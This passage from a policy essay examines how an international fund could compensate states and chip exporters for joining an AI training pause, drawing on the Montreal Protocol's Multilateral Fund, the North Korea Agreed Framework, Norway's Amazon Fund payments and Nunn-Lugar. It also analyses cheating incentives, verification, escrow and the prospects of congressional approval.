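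In Aarne and Petrie's model, whether a state gains by cheating depends on how quickly rivals detect it. The agreement is worth 1 to the state, and cheating is worth W × (1 − D) × P, where W is the value of winning the race that follows, D is the risk of catastrophe, and P is the cheat's chance of winning. Their main values are 1.5 for W and 10% for D. If rivals notice quickly, P stays near 50% and cheating is worth only 0.68. If the cheat builds up enough of a lead to raise P to 90%, cheating is worth 1.22. To make complying the better choice, a payment would then have to be worth more than a fifth of everything else the state gets from the agreement.

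Aarne and Petrie think W could be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity. At 10, cheating is worth 4.5 times as much as the agreement even with a 50% chance of winning, so the payment would have to be worth 3.5 times the agreement.

Fear of catastrophe can deter cheating where money can't. Aarne and Petrie note that above a certain risk of catastrophe, cheating is never worthwhile, however likely the cheat is to win. They give this threshold as 1/W, where W is the prize for winning, but their own inequality implies 1 − 1/W, which is 33% when W is 1.5 and 90% when W is 10. As one would expect, a larger prize takes more fear to offset.

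The fund's money can therefore influence exporters and data-centre owners, but the leading AI powers will comply only if they fear the technology or expect rivals to catch them early. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes a similar argument without using mathematics. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, considers perfect verification impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance is rational. She proposes agreeing on early warning signs, such as an unusual jump in computing, that would trigger a slowdown before anyone had a dangerous system.

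### How the Multilateral Fund pays China

The Multilateral Fund's *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee* covers the first stage of China's HCFC phase-out. The Fund promised $270 million in yearly instalments in return for limits on consumption, measured in ODP tonnes, which weight each chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer.

| Year | Limit on consumption (ODP tonnes) | Funding |
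|---|---|---|
| 2011 | None | $127.0 million |
| 2012 | None | $32.9 million |
| 2013 | 18,865 | $37.8 million |
| 2014 | 18,865 | $32.4 million |
| 2015 | 16,979 | $39.9 million |

To receive a tranche, China had to show that it had met the limit in every year for which data were due, and an independent body had to confirm this. China also needed an enforceable system of licences and quotas, a plan for the next year's work, and proof that it had paid out more than 20% of the previous tranche. Inspectors also had to check a random sample of at least 5% of the production lines that finished converting that year.

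If China reported 200 converted lines and 10 of them had not changed, inspectors who visited a 5% sample, or 10 lines, would have a 41% chance of finding at least one false report. Visiting 40 lines would raise the chance to 90%.

If China exceeded a limit, it would not be entitled to further money until it had caught up. The committee could also deduct $160 for each ODP kilogram above the limit, twice what the Fund was paying on average for each kilogram of reductions. Exceeding the 2015 limit by 1% could therefore cost China $27 million, a tenth of the five-year total. The committee decides case by case whether to apply the deduction.

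The payment schedule weakened these conditions. The 2013 tranche was due at the end of that year, before China had to report its consumption, so the committee could release 73% of the money without checking any annual limit. The 2015 limit was the first to require a cut below China's starting level, and nobody could check it until after the last tranche. China still had a reason to meet it because it expected money for later stages. Early payment made sense because factories needed new equipment before they could stop using the old chemicals.

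The agreement also gave the World Bank a conflict of interest. The Bank selected the body that verified China's national consumption, while earning $5.3 million in fees for managing the plan for one industry. An AI fund should choose verifiers who earn nothing from continued payments.

In practice, the Fund has been patient with countries that miss their targets. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2026), five countries reported consumption above their HCFC limit for 2025, and four of them had agreed phase-out plans. Twelve countries that had not yet submitted their 2025 data still asked the committee for money at its July meeting.

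North Korea is an extreme example. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/15* found it in breach of the Protocol after the Fund had approved $22.9 million to help it comply. Under the Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*, it remained eligible for help, subject to UN sanctions. According to a later Secretariat decision, North Korea never explained discrepancies in its 2021 data, despite repeated requests. Continuing to offer help is reasonable when a country has broken a limit because it lacks equipment or skills, but it would be a poor response to a government that had deliberately trained a forbidden model.

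Checking reported consumption also does little to reveal unreported factories. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, years after countries had reported ending its production. Later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. In July 2026 the Fund's committee agreed to pilot projects to improve atmospheric monitoring, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

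A deduction for each unit above the limit would work less well for AI. Ten extra tonnes of HCFCs do ten times the damage of one, but a single forbidden training run might cause the catastrophe the pause is meant to prevent. The fund could deduct a set amount for each chip an owner failed to account for, and stop all payments after a forbidden run.

### Eight years of frozen reactors

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, the United States arranged aid for North Korea, a hostile state, in return for a freeze that IAEA inspectors would monitor. The freeze covered a working reactor, two unfinished ones and a plant that extracted plutonium, all of which could have supplied a weapons programme.

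In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern reactors, less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. North Korea had to satisfy the IAEA about its past nuclear work before it received key nuclear parts for the new reactors, and it would finish dismantling its old reactors only when the new ones were complete.

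The freeze held at the monitored sites for eight years, but the payments fell behind schedule. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium, KEDO, to supply the oil and build the reactors. Congress approved the oil money one year at a time and sometimes provided less than the oil cost, so KEDO went into debt and shipments ran late. Arguments over financing and political crises delayed the reactors. Workers poured the first concrete in August 2002, by which time North Korea had expected the first reactor to be almost finished.

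That October, American officials visiting Pyongyang said they knew that North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. They reported that the North Koreans had admitted it, but North Korea denied this. The freeze covered only the plutonium sites, but the Agreed Framework also committed North Korea to carry out an earlier agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment.

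KEDO stopped shipping oil to North Korea in December 2002. Within weeks North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then restarted its reactor and extracted plutonium from fuel that had been under seal. It tested a bomb in October 2006, a few months after KEDO abandoned the new reactors.

The United States had spent about $400 million through KEDO, mostly on oil. The unfinished reactors had cost about $1.5 billion, nearly all of it from South Korea and Japan. The total comes to about $240 million for each year of the freeze. For that price, North Korea made no plutonium at the frozen sites, and it never finished the two larger reactors, which could have produced enough for dozens of bombs. But it still looked for another way to build a bomb.

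It is still unclear how far North Korea's uranium programme had advanced in 2002. By 2007 American intelligence officials had only moderate confidence that the country was pursuing enrichment on a large scale. The suspicion proved well founded in 2010, when North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant. Yet stopping the oil shipments because of the programme also ended the part of the deal that inspectors could verify. An AI fund that suspects a state of forbidden research should avoid responding in a way that ends the monitoring of that state's chips.

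### Norway's payments after the fact

Norway took much less risk when it began supporting Brazil's Amazon Fund in 2008, because it paid only after satellites had measured a fall in deforestation. The fund compared each year's clearing with a ten-year average and valued the avoided emissions at $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2006, for example, clearing was about 5,500 square kilometres below the average of 19,500. At 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare, that came to about 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and allowed the fund to accept up to $1 billion in donations.

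Norway gave about $1.2 billion over the following decade. In 2019, while deforestation was rising, President Jair Bolsonaro's government dissolved the fund's oversight committees without the donors' agreement. Norway withheld a payment of about $33 million. Much of the money it had already given stayed in Brazil's national development bank, where it could not finance new projects until President Lula restored the committees in January 2023.

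Deforestation in Brazil continued to rise after Norway stopped paying, and in 2021 it reached its highest level in 15 years. Satellites were almost certain to detect the clearing, but $33 million was trivial compared with the income from cattle and soya. In North Korea's case, the reward of two reactors was large, but the evidence of cheating was disputed.

Norway could pay Brazil afterwards because Brazil had its own reasons to protect the forest and could afford to enforce its laws before the money arrived. An exporter that gave up $66 billion a year, the central estimate for South Korea, would need its money much sooner.

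### What inspectors could certify

An AI fund should pay for what inspectors can confirm. Scher and colleagues propose finding and tracking chips through a combination of supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, monitoring of electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant features could reduce the number of visits and allow more uses of the chips.

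The confidence levels below are rough judgements, because nobody has run such a system for AI.

| What the fund wants to know | Main evidence | Likely confidence |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a declared site holds | Physical counts and sales records | High |
| Where newly made chips go | Monitoring of the few advanced plants | High |
| Whether a declared site is running | Electricity meters | High |
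| Whether its chips are doing permitted work | Physical access, later on-chip features | Moderate, and higher once the features exist |
| Whether a state has a large undeclared site | Intelligence, electricity use, challenge inspections | Moderate |
| Whether researchers are doing forbidden work | Interviews and whistleblowers | Low |

Aarne and Petrie propose a security processor, which is one kind of on-chip feature. They believe a basic system could expand fairly quickly but very high assurance would take longer. They expect some small amounts of compute to remain unregistered, but doubt that this would prevent control of the most powerful models. Their view is plausible while frontier training needs thousands of chips, but would become less plausible if better methods reduced that number.

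Regular payments should depend on the first four rows of the table. A state can prove how many chips it has declared but not that it has no secret site, so a fund that required proof of both would never pay. Evidence of a secret site or forbidden research should instead lead to an investigation, and to penalties if investigators confirm a breach.

### Holding the money in escrow

An escrow account would protect both sides. Contributors would pay a neutral institution in advance, and it would release the money when inspectors certified compliance. The exporter would know that the money existed, and contributors would know that it had not yet left the account. The interim nuclear deal with Iran is a precedent. In the first half of 2014, Iran received $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil revenue in instalments, some of which were released only after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had diluted enriched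 uranium.

The account could release $16.5 billion to South Korea every three months. At a 5% discount rate, waiting three months for each instalment would cost the country about $200 million. The fund would still have to pay in advance for converting plants.

The fund's account would need protection from unrelated disputes. The Green Climate Fund's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea* records that work under a grant to North Korea stopped because a UN committee refused to exempt the work from sanctions, not because of how the country had used the money. If an American bank held an AI fund's money, the US government could freeze it during a trade dispute. Contributors should agree where to keep the money and exempt it from their own sanctions before they pay any in.

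### Who decides when the evidence is unclear

The draft treaty's Executive Council would at first include only the United States and China, so it would probably deadlock if either accused the other. A committee modelled on the Multilateral Fund's would let any four recipients block a penalty. A better design would have the technical body issue the certificate, with payment following automatically unless an independent panel stopped it. The World Trade Organization uses a similar rule, under which a panel's ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it or a party appeals. But the United States began blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body in 2017, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear new appeals, so a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing. An AI fund should therefore appoint its panel, and substitutes, before payments begin.

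The panel would also have to decide how much evidence justifies stopping a payment. If inspectors wrongly accuse a complying state with probability f, that state sometimes loses its money too, and the condition becomes:

(p − f) × (T + S) ≥ G

Suppose a state has $15 billion at stake. If the panel has a 60% chance of catching it cheating and a 5% chance of falsely accusing it when it complies, the fund deters cheating that would gain the state up to $8.25 billion. Accepting weaker evidence might raise the chance of catching a cheat to 70% and the chance of a false accusation to 30%. The fund would then deter cheating only for gains of up to $6 billion, because the higher risk of false accusation would reduce the benefit of complying.

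When evidence of a breach is ambiguous, the fund could hold one instalment in escrow and keep paying the others while inspectors investigate. The accused state could speed up the investigation by allowing more intrusive visits. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such openness could also help a state that has cheated to rebuild trust, though the discovery of one secret data centre would make everyone wonder whether there were others. If the panel had not confirmed a breach within a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, the state would receive the instalment with interest.

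### If a contributor defaults

The Multilateral Fund's early record is better than that of the climate funds. By November 2008, governments had paid 94% of the $2.05 billion they owed for 1991 to 2005, excluding disputed contributions (Multilateral Fund, 2008). Developing countries still had to meet their targets while $119 million was unpaid. An exporter owed $66 billion could probably tolerate a 6% shortfall, or $4 billion, for a while, but not the loss of a third of its money.

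The pause agreement should therefore specify what recipients may do if a contributor fails to pay. China's HCFC agreement has a mild version of this clause, since China's promise not to seek extra money depends on the committee providing the agreed funding. A state that exports AI chips could continue to comply in full while a reserve covered a missed payment. If the reserve ran out, the exporter could resume some chip sales to monitored data centres, in proportion to the money it was owed. The training ban and inspections would continue to apply. If a default instead released every recipient from all its obligations, a contributor could end the pause by not paying.

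## Winning approval to pay a rival state

Contributors' legislatures have to approve a year's money before it can go into escrow. The US Congress has paid to dismantle Moscow's weapons, and American contributions to the Multilateral Fund have reached China, but the sums never exceeded a few hundred million dollars a year. Under the UN scale of assessments, the American share of a pause fund would be $20.9 billion.

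Most of that money would go to South Korea, Taiwan and other friendly governments. A payment to China would come up only if Beijing refused to absorb its own losses, and it would be far harder to pass.

### Paying Moscow to scrap its weapons

In November 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart with about 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, proposed letting the president spend up to $500 million from the defence budget to help destroy them. The timing was bad because President Bush's critics were already accusing him of caring more about foreigners than Americans.

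The sponsors insisted that the money was not aid. Robert Byrd, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee and had for years voted against most foreign aid, told his constituents that he supported the plan because it made the United States safer, according to the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991). Other senators argued that defending against the weapons would cost more than destroying them. The sponsors had also dropped humanitarian aid and the retraining of Soviet soldiers from the plan. The Senate approved it by 86 votes to 8, although the White House had not taken a position.

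The final law, the U.S. Congress's *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991*, lowered the limit to $400 million. Before spending any of it, the president had to certify that the recipient was committed to:

- investing substantially in the work itself;
- forgoing excessive military modernisation and not replacing the destroyed weapons;
- keeping their nuclear material out of new weapons;
- helping the United States verify the destruction;
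- complying with arms control agreements;
- respecting human rights, including those of minorities.

The president also had to notify Congress 15 days before committing any money and report every quarter on what he had spent. The programme was to use American technology and technicians where feasible, and its terms could include repayment in oil or minerals.

The conditions were looser than they look, because a president could certify that a government was "committed" to something it had not yet done. But few presidents would want to certify China's commitment to human rights, so an AI fund would do better to leave that condition out.

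The money moved slowly at first. In July 1992 most of the $400 million was not yet tied to specific projects, according to *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. But Congress kept up its support, providing $300 million to $400 million a year until 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*. Russia eventually ended the arrangement, announcing in 2012, when it was much richer, that it would not renew the agreement in its existing form.

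### Buying the uranium

A second deal with Moscow avoided the aid question by making the payment a purchase. In February 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into fuel for American power stations over 20 years. That was enough uranium for 20,000 warheads, according to Pavlov and Rybachenkov's retrospective on the deal. An American company bought the fuel and resold it to power companies. The fuel met about a third of American reactors' need for enrichment services, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013).

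*Megatons to Megawatts*, by the buyer's successor, Centrus, describes the programme as worth $8 billion "at no cost to taxpayers". That comes to $400 million a year, or $400,000 per warhead. The claim about taxpayers is slightly overstated. GAO reported that in October 2000 the Energy Department announced $630 million in spending, partly to keep an American enrichment plant ready to restart if fuel supplies failed. Russian imports were one of several pressures on that plant.

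The uranium deal could run for 20 years because diluted uranium had paying customers. The nearest Chinese equivalent would be selling inference on chips no longer used for training. American companies could buy it, but many would refuse to send their data to China. The idea suits South Korea better, since American companies already buy its memory and could sign long contracts for chips in monitored data centres. Those companies would still need a subsidy to buy more than their customers wanted.

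### American money in China

By May 1997 China was the Multilateral Fund's largest recipient, with almost $150 million, or 26% of the total, according to GAO's *International Environment*. Sen. Dan Sullivan's *Sullivan, Barrasso Introduce Bill to End China's Unfair Advantage* (2022) puts China's receipts at nearly $1.4 billion and American contributions to the Fund at nearly $1 billion.

Those figures come from opponents of the payments, but the first is plausible. The Fund promised China $270 million for the first stage of its plan to cut HCFC consumption, and UNEP (2013) announced up to $380 million more for closing HCFC production. Contributions are pooled, so American money can't be traced to particular Chinese factories. If the United States supplied a fifth to a quarter of the money, its share of the $1.4 billion was $280 million to $350 million, or roughly $10 million a year.

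These payments became a serious issue in September 2022, when the Senate considered the Kigali Amendment on HFCs. According to the Congressional Record's *Treaty Document No. 117–1* (2022), Senator John Barrasso complained that the United States was borrowing from China to pay a fund that gave the money back to China. The Senate then voted 96–0 to declare that China is not a developing country. Minutes later, according to the Record, it ratified the amendment 69–27, five votes more than the required two-thirds.

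The Senate attached a condition, but this declaration required only that the United States propose removing China from the list of developing countries, and China is still on the list. One supporter of ratification readily accepted the declaration and argued in the Congressional Record that the treaty would help American businesses and meet the challenge from China. Senators could condemn the payments and still vote for the treaty that continued them because American manufacturers stood to gain from it.

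The House voted 415–0 in March 2023 for a bill against China's developing-country status, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Senate Advances Bill That Would End Biden's 'Developing Nation' Handouts to China*. Sullivan and Barrasso's bill to stop American contributions until that status changed did not become law. A pause fund could not count on such leniency, since $10 million a year is easy to overlook and the fund would presumably need far more.

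### When Washington refuses

Byrd also led the best-known refusal. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution he had written with Chuck Hagel, a Republican, on the climate treaty that governments were about to negotiate in Kyoto. According to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*, the resolution opposed signing any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting limits for developing countries over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Its preamble named China among the developing countries, according to the U.S. Congress. The resolution was not binding, but President Clinton never sent the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate.

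The senators objected to a rival's exemption from limits, not to a payment. An AI pause that bound China and the United States equally would pass the first test, but the second would be harder to pass. The central estimate of American losses, $79 billion, is only about 0.25% of the country's yearly output. But senators would also hear from voters whose retirement savings had fallen, and in one investor's model, large American companies lose more than a quarter of their market value at once.

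Recent refusals have come from the president. In January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including the UN climate convention and its scientific panel, according to the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The next day his administration withdrew the country from the Green Climate Fund and gave up its board seat, as the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced in *Treasury Announces the United States' Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund* (2026).

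The list of 66 includes the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine. Scher and colleagues cite its sister organisation, a centre for former Soviet scientists, as a model for employing AI experts. The Multilateral Fund is not on the list.

Early in 2026 both houses of Congress voted to fund UN programmes that the White House had wanted to end, according to Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes*. But a vote in Congress is of limited use to a compensation fund if the president will not send the money.

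### What voters might accept

Survey experiments suggest that voters will support paying for international agreements, depending on the terms. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve tested this in "Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design" (2013). In a conjoint experiment, they asked about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between agreements whose features varied at random, to isolate the effect of each feature. Support fell as the cost to households rose. It grew when more countries took part, when a recognised principle of fairness determined each country's share of the cost, and when countries that missed their targets faced a small penalty.

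In "Obtaining Public Support for North-South Climate Funding" (2014), Robert Gampfer, Thomas Bernauer and Aya Kachi asked Americans and Germans more directly about sending money abroad. Respondents were more willing to pay when other donors contributed too, when the recipient had an efficient government, and when donors and recipients decided together how to spend the money. The last result supports giving donors and recipients equal votes, as the Multilateral Fund does, although voters in donor countries might be expected to dislike that arrangement.

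Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch found broader support in surveys of 8,000 people in four European countries and the United States. They described a worldwide carbon price that would fund an equal income for everyone on Earth. About three quarters of Europeans and just over half of Americans supported it, even after learning that it would cost the typical person in their country money.

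None of these studies tested a large payment to a military rival, and they surveyed people before any politician had campaigned against the idea. Split among American households, $20.9 billion would come to about $160 a year each, a figure an opponent could easily use in an advertisement.

Polls find plenty of support for slowing AI development. In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on superhuman AI, 64% said that such AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. In a 2023 survey of 2,444 Americans by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 51% supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it. Neither survey measured what people would pay for a pause, and no published poll appears to have measured whether they would pay another country to join one.

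### How a payment to China would differ

Senators could measure the Soviet threat by counting weapons. At least 12,000 of the warheads could reach the United States, and members of the Intelligence Committee had heard warnings that the government controlling them might fall. The risk from AI can't be measured that way, and experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The Nunn-Lugar programme also destroyed Soviet weapons while requiring the United States to give up only money, whereas under a pause Congress would be paying China and making American companies pause too.

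The Soviet Union was weak and had asked for help. Senator David Boren told colleagues in 1991 that its economy might shrink by 30% that year. China, by contrast, has the world's second-largest economy and has not asked to be paid for pausing. A grant for closing Chinese chip lines could also free other funds for the Chinese army. Congress tried to address the same risk with Soviet aid in 1991 by requiring a commitment to forgo excessive military modernisation. China would be unlikely to accept a limit on its armed forces as a condition of an AI payment.

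Size alone may not stop Congress from approving a payment. The American share of the fund would be 52 times the first Nunn-Lugar authorisation, without adjusting for inflation. But in April 2024, six months after the president's request, Congress approved about $95 billion, mostly for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. That equals the estimated cost of a pause fund's first year. The main recipients were friends of the United States, however, and supporters stressed that much of the money would go to American weapons factories. The vote is therefore a hopeful precedent for compensating South Korea, but little evidence that Congress would pay China.

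A pause fund would have less work to offer American companies. They could supply monitoring equipment and security features for chips, but these would be a small part of the total cost, and inspection contracts could not replace the wages and taxes South Korea would lose. Nvidia would also have no reason to lobby for a pause, whereas the chemical companies had a reason to lobby for the Kigali Amendment.

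Audits would be the easiest feature to copy, but the way Congress usually funds programs could delay payments. It normally approves money one year at a time, as it did for North Korea's fuel oil under the Agreed Framework. For a pause fund, it would have to put the full amount in escrow beforehand and let inspectors decide when to release it. Members who wanted a chance to block each payment would resist.

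### If China were the payer

China could also pay the United States, if the United States wanted compensation for giving up a lead in AI. China's legislature would be no obstacle, since it has never rejected a government budget. But China's leaders would have to explain why a country that calls itself developing was paying a richer one, so they would probably prefer buying American goods to paying directly.

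China has made a promise of that kind before. In a trade deal signed in January 2020, it agreed to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, found that it bought none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic accounts for some of the shortfall, but Bown considered the targets unrealistic from the start. If an American government accepted promised purchases as payment for a pause, it should therefore ask for a deposit.

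In late 2026, the United States and China were not close to a deal in which one would pay the other for restraint on AI. Trump still opposed international control of AI, Xi had not offered to stop training it, and neither had publicly proposed such a payment.

### Getting round the direct cheque

Suppose the US government decided that China would need to be $10 billion a year better off to join the pause. The table compares ways to provide that gain, using illustrative figures.

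| Route | Cost to the US Treasury | New vote in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grant | $10 billion | Yes |
| International fund with a 22% ceiling | $2.2 billion | Yes |
| Tariff cuts, with a fifth of the benefit reaching Chinese sellers | $50 billion in lost revenue | Not for tariffs the president imposed alone |
| Licences to buy American chips | None | No, unless Congress blocks them |
| China compensates its own companies | None | No |

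In the last and simplest route, each power would pay its own companies, so neither legislature would have to defend paying a rival. Washington did something similar during the trade war of 2018 and 2019, when China cut its purchases of American crops. The first Trump administration announced up to $28 billion for farmers, using an existing Agriculture Department fund instead of asking Congress for a new programme. No such fund exists for chip companies, and $79 billion would need a vote in Congress.

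Having each government compensate its own companies would not help a power that loses more than it gains from a pause, because its government would still be worse off after paying them. Each side would also worry that the other's compensation was funding secret research. The agreement could require both governments to publish what they paid and let inspectors check that the recipients had stopped training.

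Tariff cuts are an expensive way to compensate China because much of the benefit goes to Americans. Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that American buyers bore almost the full cost of the 2018 tariffs, so those buyers would probably receive most of the benefit of removing them. Chinese companies would gain mainly by selling more. Tariff cuts might therefore be popular with American shoppers, but they are an imprecise way to compensate Beijing, and the next president could reverse them.

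Licences for American chips would cost the Treasury nothing and replace some of Nvidia's lost sales. But they would be useful to China only if it wanted the chips, and in 2025 Chinese regulators, apparently to protect domestic chip makers, discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 after Washington had agreed to license it. Many members of Congress would also try to block the sales because the chips would still be in China if the pause collapsed. The United States could limit that risk by licensing chips only for monitored data centres and requiring them to have features that let inspectors check their use.

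An international fund would divide the cost, but people could still see who received the money. In a single speech, Barrasso drew on three decades of Multilateral Fund accounts to complain about China. Such a fund would also depend on the United States, which accounts for 95% of the arrears to the UN's regular budget, according to UN officials cited in Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes*.

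The fund's rules could bar the United States and China from receiving anything. Congress would then vote only on compensating South Korea, Taiwan and poorer countries, which its members could defend as paying friends to help contain a danger. China's reasons to join the pause would have to be chip licences, trade terms and its own fear of AI. If those were not enough, making China eligible for the fund's money would not persuade it either.
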